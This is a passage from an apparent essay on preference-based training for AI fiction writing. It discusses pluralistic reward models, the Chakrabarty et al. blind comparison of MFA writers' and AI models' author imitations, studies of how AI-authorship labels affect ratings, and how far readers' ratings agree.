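### Objectives that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a spread of scores for each text. In one version it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

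P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread flags a text that people judge differently.

They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, some judged for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. On pairs of replies to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. This fell to 13% when the researchers predicted a distribution of scores for each reply and used its 1st percentile as the score.

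That kind of caution makes sense for dangerous answers, but in fiction it would penalise any story that a minority hates, which pushes the model further towards C. Scoring by the top of the spread would reward divisive stories. The developer still has to decide which end of the spread to use. The means also don't show how strongly readers feel, because an even split always gives two texts the same mean.

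Other methods make the score depend on the reader. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) adds a hidden variable z that stands for the reader's taste:

P(x over y | z) = e^s(x,z) / (e^s(x,z) + e^s(y,z)).

In a simulated robot task where users wanted different goals, an ordinary reward model averaged the goals, while this model recovered a separate reward for each. Applied to our readers, it could give each of them their first choice.

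A personalised reward model needs a record of who made each choice, which ordinary preference pairs lack. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) criticises this requirement. The model also needs some evidence of the taste of the person now asking for a story. Shirali and colleagues warn of high training and storage costs if every type of reader has a separate reward model. A cheaper design learns a few shared features and gives each reader her own weights on them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) finds that this works only if the readers in the data differ enough to reveal the features that matter. Halpern and colleagues also worry that personalisation would narrow the range of material people see.

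A model that knows nothing about the person asking can still vary its output. If it writes A, B and C in the groups' proportions of 40%, 35% and 25%, a random reader gets her favourite about 35% of the time, up from 25% when the model always writes C. But she gets her least favourite about 37% of the time, which never happens if it always writes C. Training a model to match a human spread of answers may also have side effects. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that a very small model lost its creative ability after it was trained to match the range of answers people gave to game-show questions.

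A maximal lottery can also be a mixture, but it must be one that no other mixture can beat in majority comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that, among methods that use anonymous choices, it has the smallest worst-case loss of average liking, up to minor terms. In the colour example it would pick blue. For our readers it would still choose only C, because C beats both rivals head to head, so a developer who objects to C needs a different goal as well as a fairer voting method.

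One such goal is to protect the worst-served group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the gap between the pooled score and a group's own score has a minimum size, which grows as the group's taste becomes more distinctive and as its share of the readers shrinks. In their test with film reviews, a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The model trained on the pooled score wrote very positive text and ignored brevity. Their alternative estimates a separate reward s_u for each group u, inferring the groups from the choices, and then looks for the model that achieves

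max over models of (min over groups u of the average s_u),

less the usual penalty for distance from the starting model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adapts DPO in a similar spirit. It supplies the group's identity with each request and minimises the training loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

For our readers, leaving the penalty aside, the answer again depends on how strongly they prefer their first choice to their second. If a second choice is worth more than half a first choice, the worst-off group does best when the model always writes C. If it is worth less than half, that group does best when the model writes each story a third of the time, whatever the sizes of the groups. Shirali and colleagues object that choices alone can't show which group is worst off. Adding 5 points to all of one group's scores changes none of its choices, but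 may make another group look worse off. For this reason they favour the average across readers, though estimating that average also takes more information than anonymous choices provide.

### When disagreement is only noise

All these remedies assume that readers who choose differently have different tastes. But a 60–40 split for C over A could come from readers with the same tastes, who all like C slightly more and choose it 60% of the time. In that case C is the better story for everyone, and the pooled score should rank it higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, pooled scores rank texts by average liking if random variation affects every text in the same way.

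Treating noise as taste also causes problems. A model that sorts inconsistent readers into types splits its data and learns preferences that nobody holds. An objective that minimises the worst group's loss may focus on a group that chooses almost at random, because that group is hard to predict, even though it has no consistent taste to learn. Asking the same readers about the same texts again can distinguish noise from taste, which anonymous pairs can't do.

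## Blind comparisons by trained writers and general readers

General readers may have different tastes from trained readers, or they may just choose less consistently. One way to investigate is to show both groups the same pairs of texts without saying who wrote them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, using passages by AI models and by writers from graduate creative-writing programmes. They preregistered the study, publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. In March 2026 they released a revised version with about four times as many general readers. Their main interest was copyright law, where courts consider whether works made by copying compete with the originals, so they asked both the writers and the models to imitate well-known authors.

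### The task

With help from five doctoral students in English literature, the researchers chose 50 authors with distinctive styles, including Virginia Woolf, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of another of the author's passages. From this summary, they had to write up to 450 words in the author's style. The summary for Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation* described a narrator whose friend is presumed dead after the September 11 attacks, and who keeps rewatching footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower.

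The 28 human writers were nearly all students or recent graduates of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, such as those at Iowa, Michigan and New York University. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three of them imitated each author, which produced 150 passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief and each wrote one passage per author, for another 150. The researchers paired each human passage with an AI passage imitating the same author.

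The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates born in the United States or Britain, so they were better educated than the public as a whole. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Readers chose which passage in each pair was better written. In a separate question that also showed the author's original, they chose which passage came closer to its style. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, making 10,920 choices in all, 1,440 of them by trained readers.

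The instructions told readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness when judging quality. They didn't mention originality or surprise, so they may have favoured smooth writing over strange writing. The summary also supplied the events of each passage, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent any. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, replies that choosing words, syntax and point of view is still creative work. That's true, but the task tests only part of what a reader would want from the phone-call story.

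### Prompted models, and a split between the two groups

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. They divide the odds that a reader chooses the AI passage by the odds that a reader chooses the human one. With only two passages to choose from, each of these odds is the reciprocal of the other. If AI wins a share p of the choices, the odds ratio is therefore

(p / (1 − p))².

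An odds ratio of 4 here means that AI wins two comparisons for every one it loses, not four. The researchers' published win rates for their fine-tuned models fit this conversion. The shares below come from applying it to the revised version's odds ratios for writing quality.

| Readers and AI passages | Odds ratio | AI's share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% |
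| General readers, prompted models | 1.82 | 57% |
| Trained readers, fine-tuned models | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 5.42 | 70% |

When the models worked from the brief alone, trained readers clearly preferred the human writing, while general readers leaned towards AI. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that a majority of trained readers judged the human passage better written in 82.7% of pairs. Trained readers also thought the human passages were closer to the author's style (odds ratio 0.16), while general readers had no clear preference on style. Training a model on these choices would push it in opposite directions depending on which group made them.

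Trained readers also agreed with each other more than general readers did. The trained readers' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.41 on the quality of the prompted passages and 0.58 on style. In the first version of the study, the general readers' kappas were between 0.07 and 0.22 on all questions. A group can lean towards AI overall even if its members hardly agree about any particular pair. If every reader had a 57% chance of choosing AI on every pair, regardless of the passages, AI would win about 57% of the choices, but kappa would be about zero.

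Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement among general readers because they thought general readers' tastes vary widely. Low agreement could also come from readers choosing inconsistently, and the study can't separate the two explanations because nobody judged the same pair twice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that researchers should recruit experts for judgments like these. The trained readers' agreement makes their judgments a more consistent training signal. Whether it makes those judgments more accurate depends on where the readers' shared taste came from, which is Bourdieu's question. Some of the trained readers raised it themselves. One said in an interview that MFA students arrive having read the same books and then learn to write in one particular way. Another compared the sameness of AI prose to the sameness that American MFA programmes encourage.

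### Fine-tuning on one author's books

For the second part of the study, the researchers picked 30 of the 50 authors, all living, and bought e-books of their complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise what happens in each one. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author. Each training example asked for a passage of a certain length with the summarised content in the author's style, and the answer was the original passage. They used GPT-4o because it was the only one of the three models that customers could fine-tune.

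Each of the 30 models then wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human passages on the same content, making 90 pairs. They kept the author's own version of the test passage out of the fine-tuning data and checked that the models weren't copying phrases word for word. GPT-4o may still have seen some of these books in pretraining.

Trained readers now preferred the AI passages, modestly for quality and strongly for style. They chose the AI passage about 58% of the time for quality (odds ratio 1.87) and about 74% of the time for style (odds ratio 8.16). The 95% confidence interval for quality runs from 1.16 to 3.02, or 52% to 63% of choices. Their agreement on quality also rose, from 0.41 to 0.67.

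The researchers made two other changes that complicate the comparison with the prompted models. They generated a new passage when a model copied text or left out part of the content, which they say rarely happened. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar, typing errors, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned output, so some of the gain may come from proofreading. The prompted passages came from three models and the fine-tuned ones from GPT-4o alone. The difference in authors matters less, because AI's win rate on quality for the same 30 authors rose by a median of 13 percentage points after fine-tuning.

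The gain varied by author. In the first version's data, the two groups of readers combined chose the fine-tuned models' passages in more than half of the quality comparisons for 23 of the 30 authors, and the lead was statistically clear for 10. For a few authors, readers chose the AI passages less often after fine-tuning than with prompting. But each author's result rests on a single AI passage, and the model might have written a better or worse one on another attempt.

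The study found almost no relation between the amount of an author's text used for training and readers' preference for the imitations. Tony Tulathimutte had published two books, while Haruki Murakami's model trained on 22. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have earned $25,000 for the same number of words. That comparison leaves out the work of planning a book and making raw passages publishable.

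### A larger sample of general readers

The first version of the study, with 131 general readers and five for each pair, had less decisive results, which the researchers described as mixed. Readers preferred the prompted models' passages for quality, with an odds ratio of 1.55, but not for style, where the ratio was 0.86 and the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers also reported that readers chose AI for quality 61% of the time, but their odds ratio implies about 55%. In the companion paper, 56% of majority verdicts favored AI, which supports the lower figure.

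After fine-tuning, trained and general readers preferred the same side on quality, but general readers preferred it more strongly. The odds ratio was 1.87 for trained readers and 5.42 for general readers, the latter measured with 516 readers. The first group of general readers had given a ratio of 2.42, which was not detectably different from the trained readers' and suggested that a good enough imitation of an author would please both groups about equally.

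The estimate from the larger sample lies well above the first one's 95% confidence interval, which ended at 3.57, and a larger sample doesn't usually move an estimate that far. Both samples came from Prolific under similar rules, so the readers probably differed in some way that those rules didn't control. That should make a developer cautious about treating one paid panel's preference as the public's. The direction of the preference was the same in both samples, and is safer to rely on than its size.

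### Detectors and clichés

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

In the prompted condition, trained readers were much less likely to choose a passage with a high Pangram score. The odds of being chosen for style were 6.3 times lower at the highest score than at the lowest. This adds little to the finding that trained readers preferred the human passages, because nearly all the human passages scored close to 0 and nearly all the AI passages close to 1. The factor of 6.3 is also equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.16, the figure already reported for style. The relation disappeared after fine-tuning, but by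 then hardly any AI passage had a high score.

The researchers then looked for features of the prose that explained the penalty. For clichés, they asked Claude 4.1 Opus to list candidates in each passage and counted only those that two of the researchers independently judged to be real clichés. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and preference in the prompted condition, and for 1.3% after fine-tuning, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Together with two other features of style, it accounted for 25.4% before fine-tuning.

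The paper's abstract attributes the reversal to fine-tuning having removed such quirks. That seems too strong, since about three-quarters of the penalty remains unexplained, and the analysis shows only that clichés and lower preference occurred together. A more direct test would remove only the clichés from the prompted passages and ask trained readers to choose again. Still, clichés probably explain part of the gap, because trained readers often complained about them in explaining their choices.

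### The reasons readers gave

All readers had to justify their choices in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers often praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying how it achieved that. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, though Wallace is known for very long sentences.

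Trained readers wrote longer explanations than general readers, 126 words on average against 79, and quoted the text more often. They paid attention to the narrator's point of view and criticised passages that explained too much. For example, two trained readers compared imitations of Annie Ernaux in which a girl from a poor family sits in an expensive restaurant. Both independently objected to the version that kept spelling out the difference in class, and preferred the one whose narrator watches another girl eat yogurt and says she didn't know what yogurt was.

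Trained and general readers sometimes preferred different passages from the same pair. In a pair imitating Tulathimutte, a trained reader admired one passage for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, while a general reader had to reread it and preferred the other for its simple language. In another pair, a trained reader and a general reader both preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson to the human version. The model's passage describes an absent woman through a series of images, and the trained reader singled out the rhythm of "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking".

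These explanations suggest that general readers leaned towards AI writing at least partly because they like clarity. But this isn't proof, since people may choose on impulse and find reasons afterwards. Preferring clarity isn't a mistake, either. By Hume's standard, the general reader who objected to Wallace's long sentences lacked practice with that kind of writing, but a reader who understands what Wallace is doing may still dislike it.

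### How the writers responded

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them which passages AI had written. Each writer had received 15 pairs to review beforehand. In ten, another reader had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. The AI passage had been preferred in all 15 pairs, which probably made the writers' reactions stronger.

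Several of the trained readers were shocked. One was "pretty horrified" and had thought she was better at recognising AI prose. Another went back to his own work and asked himself, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" Others questioned how they had judged. One said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. If other trained readers did the same, part of the preference for fine-tuned AI comes from the conditions of the test, in which readers compared short passages without context.

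Some writers shifted their case for writing away from the finished text. One described writing as a way of seeing or thinking, which is lost when AI does the writing, even if the prose is good. This is a reason for people to keep writing, but it doesn't show that the readers chose wrongly. The interviews show how much confidence trained readers lost, but not whether their original choices or their second thoughts were better judgments, because knowing the source can change how a reader sees a passage.

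The writers had also worked from the same briefs as the people and models they judged, so they knew what each passage was meant to do and may have noticed faults or solutions that an ordinary editor wouldn't. They came from a small group of programmes, and editors or critics with different backgrounds might have chosen differently.

### Vauhini Vara against her own imitation

The study compared AI with other writers' imitations, not with the imitated authors themselves, because readers might have recognised an original passage or found it online. A student imitating Ernaux may write less well than Ernaux, and perhaps less well than the same student would in her own style. One of the writers said they had limited time and saw the task partly as paid labour.

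Vauhini Vara, a novelist and Pulitzer Prize finalist, wrote about Chakrabarty's research in a 2025 *New Yorker* essay, "What If Readers Like A.I.-Generated Fiction?", and persuaded him to let her compete with a model. She explained in Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* that the model was trained on her work and then wrote from descriptions of passages in a novel she hadn't yet published, so readers couldn't have recognised the originals. Her friend Karan Mahajan, a novelist who has read her work for about 20 years, couldn't tell her passages from the model's.

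Vara had deliberately made the test hard by choosing some passages that she thought might pass for AI, so the result doesn't show that a model could imitate any page of her book. She also tested only a few readers who knew her, and asked them to recognise her writing, not to judge which passage was better. But the result hurt her sense of originality, because she tries to do something new in each book and the model had matched prose from a book it had never seen. She said she would revise the novel with that in mind.

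In the same conversation, Mahajan pointed out that style may matter more to authors than to readers. He could imagine preferring a book with a weaker voice and a better plot. Vara replied that style can't be separated so easily from the narrator's way of seeing the world. A 450-word passage leaves out most of what makes a novel work, including plot, structure and character development. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge this, but argue that a short passage isolates the voice that a writer has to sustain in a longer work. They expect models to manage long narratives eventually. Their experiment doesn't test that, or whether readers who are impressed by a voice for one page would tire of it over a whole novel.

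The models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them. The first version of the study predicted that its findings would hold for later models, because other research had found that AI writing was uniform and not improving. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* from March 2026 that is consistent with the result for general readers. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. However, the lead was slight, the participants chose to take part, and the quiz did not test whether trained readers would still reject writing from a newer model working from a prompt.

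### Books as a training signal

Fine-tuning on a few books by a single author raised the share of comparisons in which trained readers chose AI writing from about a quarter to more than half. The model learned only to predict the author's words, without preference pairs, grades, a reward model or a rubric. This is the imitation step of post-training, which had looked too limited for fiction.

Human judgment still entered the process, but earlier. Editors and publishers had accepted the books, prize juries had honoured many of the authors, and the doctoral students had helped to select them. These people judged books and whole careers, while a preference pair records a choice between two short texts. GPT-4o had also been through its developer's post-training before the researchers began, so the study shows that the model needed no further preference data, but not that a model could do without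 preference data from the start.

Training each model on one author's books avoids some problems of learned scores. The readers' choices tested the models but didn't train them, so the models couldn't have won by learning those readers' quirks. There was also no score to over-optimize. And the models didn't have to average the tastes of many people, as a pooled reward model does, so a reader who dislikes Moshfegh can choose a model trained on Robinson instead.

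Fine-tuning on an author's books teaches a model to write like the author, but not to prefer the author's best pages to the weakest. It also can't reward a good story that resembles nothing in the books. Developers would have to choose which writers to train on instead of choosing judges. The law may restrict that choice, since Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on an author's copyrighted books shouldn't count as fair use if the model then imitates that author.

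The study also leaves open why fine-tuning on the books worked. The models may have learned to write well from good writers, or fine-tuning may mainly have removed the habits of a chat assistant, which almost any human prose might do. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4o on competent but undistinguished novels and repeating the blind test with its passages. If trained readers liked those passages just as much, the quality of the books would matter less than their human authorship.

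## General readers, AI poems and stories, and the effect of the author's label

Chakrabarty's readers chose between passages without knowing which ones AI had written. Outside an experiment, readers usually know who wrote a story, or believe they do. Several research teams have measured how much this belief changes people's ratings of a text by telling them, truthfully or falsely, who wrote it.

### The Villanova study

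Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published an experiment of this kind, *Bot or not*, in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. They took three short stories by human authors from literary magazines and collections, and had ChatGPT write three more on similar themes. Each of 1,682 adults (1,498 in a preprint) read one of the six stories. Sears and Weisberg told some readers that a person had written the story and others that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true, and asked how good and how absorbing it was.

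According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and gained a further 3% when readers believed that a person had written them. The human label helped the human stories too. If the two effects add up, a ChatGPT story still scores slightly higher than a human story when both are labeled truthfully. Sears and Weisberg told every reader who had supposedly written the story, so a Russian technology site's *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026) is wrong to claim in its headline that ChatGPT won only while readers didn't know the author.

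People with a better opinion of AI tended to give higher ratings to stories labelled as ChatGPT's, according to LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek news report on the study. The abstract of *Bot or not* identifies the AI only as ChatGPT, which has run on many models, so the result is hard to compare with tests of a particular model.

In two follow-up experiments, 905 other people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. In one experiment, 39.93% of 424 participants were right, and in the other, 51.97% of 481 were. Random guessing by 424 people would usually give between 45% and 55%, so the lower figure is probably not due to chance. Those participants seem to have noticed a difference between the stories but drawn the wrong conclusion about who wrote them. Chance also doesn't easily explain the gap between the two results, so the particular stories or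 the set-up probably affected how well people guessed.

People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. This is consistent with the finding that graduates of writing programmes could tell good imitations from bad ones, because the participants here rated their own expertise and nobody checked it.

### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

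An earlier pair of experiments, published by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in 2024, had given similar results for poetry. They chose ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the living American Dorothea Lasky, and took five poems by each, avoiding each poet's ten most popular. Then they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to "write a short poem in the style of" each poet and kept the first five results, without picking the best.

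In the first experiment, each of 1,634 Americans saw ten poems, half by one of the poets and half by ChatGPT imitating that poet, and guessed the source of each. They were right 46.6% of the time, which is reliably below chance across more than 16,000 guesses. The five poems that participants least often took for human work were all by real poets.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on seven-point scales for overall quality and 13 other qualities. Porter and Machery told a third of the participants that all the poems were by humans, another third that all were by AI, and the rest nothing. The AI poems scored about 1.05 points higher for overall quality than the human ones. Participants who believed they were reading AI poems gave scores about 0.81 points lower than those who believed the poems were by humans. The AI poems had their largest lead on rhythm (1.17 points)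 and no reliable lead on originality.

Porter and Machery used these ratings to explain the bad guesses. Participants expected to like human poems more, so when they liked the AI poems more, they took them for human. The data from participants who had no label fit this explanation, because once the researchers adjusted for the ratings, people were no longer more likely to take the AI poems for human.

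Critics objected to the poems themselves. The computer scientist Ernest Davis concluded in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) that ChatGPT had written bad verse. His frequent collaborator Gary Marcus, in *On hype and the unbearable banality*, quotes his view that the imitations could be by "a supremely untalented poet who had never read any of the poems". Marcus also asked who exactly had found ChatGPT indistinguishable from Shakespeare. Of the participants, 90% read poetry a few times a year or less. Davis's criticism doesn't make their ratings false, but it suggests that they missed faults a more practised reader would notice. The experiment had too few practised readers to test this.

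Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* attacked the source of the human poems, a website whose biography of Audre Lorde introduces her as a writer of "often angry poetry and prose". Porter and Machery named the site as their only source, but Lasky didn't appear on it. In the Cambridge Writing Centre's *AI Poetry Study* (2024), Jon Stone noted that Porter and Machery never claimed that AI could replace human poets, but he questioned their choice of poets. Four of the ten died before 1825, and a modern reader may struggle with Chaucer's English however good the poem is. ChatGPT wrote its imitations for today's readers, so the comparison partly measured the age of the language.

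Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* repeats Lasky's remark to *The Washington Post* that she didn't care who wrote a poem if people had a good experience with it.

In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence compared a newer model with living writers by posting eight stories of about 350 words on his blog. ChatGPT 5 wrote four, and Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote one each. By Lawrence's count, the four novelists had sold about 15 million books between them. Readers scored each story and guessed whether AI had written it. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that they preferred the AI stories. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that 964 readers guessed correctly for three of the eight stories on average, where chance would give four. These volunteers followed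 a novelist's blog, so they probably read much more than typical paid participants. But they don't usually read very short stories, and Lawrence (2025) expects that human writers would win every time if the test used novellas of 20,000 words.

### Enjoying, judging and identifying

News reports often treat three measurements as one. Enjoyment is what a reader gets from a text, and Sears and Weisberg came closest to measuring it with their question about absorption. Judged quality is the reader's opinion of how good the text is, which may reflect what the reader thinks others would say. Identification is whether the reader can name the source. Holloway, in *News Summary*, an article for self-publishing authors, confuses them when he writes that the 1,600 readers of a single story guessed its author. Those readers rated the story already knowing who had supposedly written it, and different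 people did the guessing.

Readers' ability to identify AI writing doesn't determine whether they like it. A reader may strongly prefer one of two stories without being able to tell who wrote them, or may recognise AI prose at once and enjoy it. How well readers identify AI writing also depends on the kind of text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants judged whether a person or a language model had written a justification for a choice. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time.

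A label can also affect enjoyment and judged quality differently. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed American author, and gave the first half to more than 650 people. They told half the readers that AI had written it and the others that Brown had. Readers who believed AI had written it rated it lower, but they were willing to give up as much money and time as the others to read the ending. So the label would affect a training signal based on ratings, but not one based on what readers would give up to finish the story.

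### Is AI writing easier to read?

Weisberg suggests that people prefer AI writing because it is clearer and more direct. In her study, the ChatGPT stories usually stated their themes, while the human stories left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did. Porter and Machery had proposed a similar explanation for poetry. Each of their AI poems had an obvious subject, and when participants explained their guesses, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones.

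There is good evidence that AI stories explain more than human stories. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a comparison of more than 50,000 AI stories with human stories, by researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind. The AI stories over-explained their themes and more often had tidy plots with a single line of action, while the human stories had more morally ambiguous choices and more complicated timelines. But readers may like AI stories for some reason other than the extra explanation.

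One possible explanation is that AI writing is mild. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who did not take part in the Villanova study, told reporters that models learn to be a sort of average, inoffensive person who can appeal to almost everyone. Similarly, a pooled reward model can favour the story nobody hates. Rhyme is another possible explanation in the poetry experiments, because 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. People who seldom read poetry may expect it to rhyme.

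"Easy to read" can mean that the sentences are easy to take in or that the meaning is easy to find. Weisberg's examples concern meaning. Some measurements suggest that AI prose is hard to process, so a text whose meaning is easy to find may still have sentences that are hard to take in.

A direct test would change how easy a story is to follow while keeping its author the same. For example, researchers could give story A, in which the engineer switches off the exchange, a closing paragraph that explains what the silence meant to him. They could do the same to a set of human stories and cut the explanations from a set of AI stories. If ease explains the preference, readers should like the edited human stories more and the edited AI stories less, and the gap should close. Researchers would also have to time the readers and ask what happened in each story, to confirm that the edits had changed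 how easy the stories were to follow. Asking the same people to reread the stories a few weeks later would test Hume's suspicion that some writing pleases at first but not for long.

If the explanation is right, a model trained on general readers' ratings would learn to state its themes even when leaving them unstated would make a better story. A developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether this has happened, because a clear story and an over-explained one may earn the same score.

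### Should the author's name count?

Readers tend to respond less favorably to stories labeled as AI-written, and this is one of the more consistent findings in this research. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave readers identical human-written stories and changed only the stated author. Readers felt less drawn into stories set in the present day when these were attributed to AI, and the effect was smaller for science fiction. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a similar penalty whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the story. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which the penalty persisted across genres, points of view and emotional tones, and even when aliens, animals or robots replaced the human characters. In the University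 of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, researchers at the university call the bias persistent and hard to reduce.

Many people see lower scores for work labelled as AI-written as prejudice that developers should keep out of training data. The words are the same under either label, so a score lowered by the label gives the model no information about its writing. Hume would agree, at least in part, since freedom from prejudice is one of his marks of a true judge. Il Foglio goes further, saying science has exposed an "aesthetic prejudice" in the belief that a story is worth more for having a life and hard work behind it.

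The experiments show that readers use the author's identity when they judge a text, but can't establish whether readers should. Someone may value an account of a mother's last phone call partly because a daughter wrote it. If they then learn that nobody made the call and value the account less, they haven't misread it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) traces the dispute through literary theory. Reader-response critics hold that people always read a text through expectations, including beliefs about who wrote it and why, while Roland Barthes and others argued that the author should be irrelevant to interpretation.

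The disagreement is about whether authorship is only evidence of a text's quality or part of what readers are judging. If it is only evidence, it should stop mattering once the reader has finished the text and can judge the quality for herself, so any remaining penalty for an AI label would be a mistake. If authorship is part of the work, a false label misinforms the reader about what she is rating, and a blind test withholds some of it. Luke Kennard, who teaches creative writing at the University of Birmingham, raises a separate objection, that AI does too much harm to writers and to the communities around data centres. This objection would apply however good the stories were, so it is a reason not to use the model but little help in judging which of its stories is better.

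Disagreement over whether authorship matters makes less difference to training than it seems to. A model can't change that it is the author, so a penalty applied equally to all its outputs is useless as a training signal, even to someone who thinks authorship matters. The penalty also cancels out in most preference pairs. When readers know that a model wrote both stories, the label lowers both scores equally, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between them.

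The penalty readers give to AI authorship doesn't cancel out when they compare a story labelled as human with one labelled as AI, or when the penalty varies by type of story, as Messingschlager and Appel found. It also doesn't cancel out when readers see no label and mark down whatever they suspect is AI. If they guess as poorly as the readers in *Bot or not*, they would often penalise the human text. Replacing the readers with model judges may not help, because *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* reports that language models also favour text with a human label. It seems safest to give readers either no label or the same true label for every text. The true label also matches ordinary use, since someone who asks a chatbot for a story knows where it came from.

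### Few stories, read once

Sears and Weisberg had 1,682 readers, enough to give a precise result for the six stories they used, but adding readers would not show whether it holds for other stories. With only three stories on each side, one weak choice from a magazine could account for much of the gap. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, used fewer readers and fewer stories, with 20 people reading two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia. Studies can use more stories, as Asano and Bastos did in *How Creative is AI writing?*, where 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing ranked endings to 25 Japanese stories.

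The results may depend on which stories are used. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave 380 readers stories from a pool of 200, and the readers found the AI stories less absorbing than the human ones, the opposite of the Villanova result. The study found no difference in how entertaining or novel the two kinds of story were. Because its pool was larger than Villanova's, its result depends less on any one story, which leaves it uncertain whether general readers find AI fiction more absorbing.

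In most of these experiments, participants were paid to read each text once. They hadn't chosen it and could not stop partway through. Abel and Johnson gave their readers a small stake by asking what they would give up to reach the ending, but even that measures only curiosity about one story, not whether a reader would want another by the same author.

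## How far readers agree, and models of one reader's taste

When a reader rates a story once, several things go into the number. Suppose she gives story A, in which the engineer switches off the exchange, six points out of seven. Most people may like the story, or she may give everything high marks. She may have a liking for this story that other readers don't share. Or she was in a good mood and would give it four next week. Researchers write the rating as a sum:

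rating = overall average + the work's general appeal + the reader's leniency + the reader's own liking for that work + noise

If many readers each rate many works once, researchers can estimate a work's general appeal from its average rating and a reader's leniency from the average rating she gives. The rest of each rating is her particular liking for that work plus noise, and no calculation on single ratings can separate the two. Researchers can separate them if she rates the same work again, because her liking carries over to the second rating and the noise doesn't.

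If we ignore leniency, and general appeal accounts for 0.2 of the variance in ratings, personal liking for 0.3 and noise for 0.5, then two readers' ratings correlate at 0.2, because they share only general appeal. One reader's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.5, because her personal liking carries over too. Personal liking is therefore 60% of her stable taste (0.3 out of 0.5). If general appeal is still 0.2 but personal liking is zero and noise is 0.8, two readers' ratings still correlate at 0.2, but everyone has the same taste and reports it unreliably. A model of one reader's taste could learn a lot about personal liking in the first case and nothing in the second, yet the two cases would look the same if each reader rated each text only once. Kappa is ambiguous in the same way, as it was for Chakrabarty's general readers.

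Averaging over many readers hides the problem. If two readers' ratings correlate at r, the average of k readers has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

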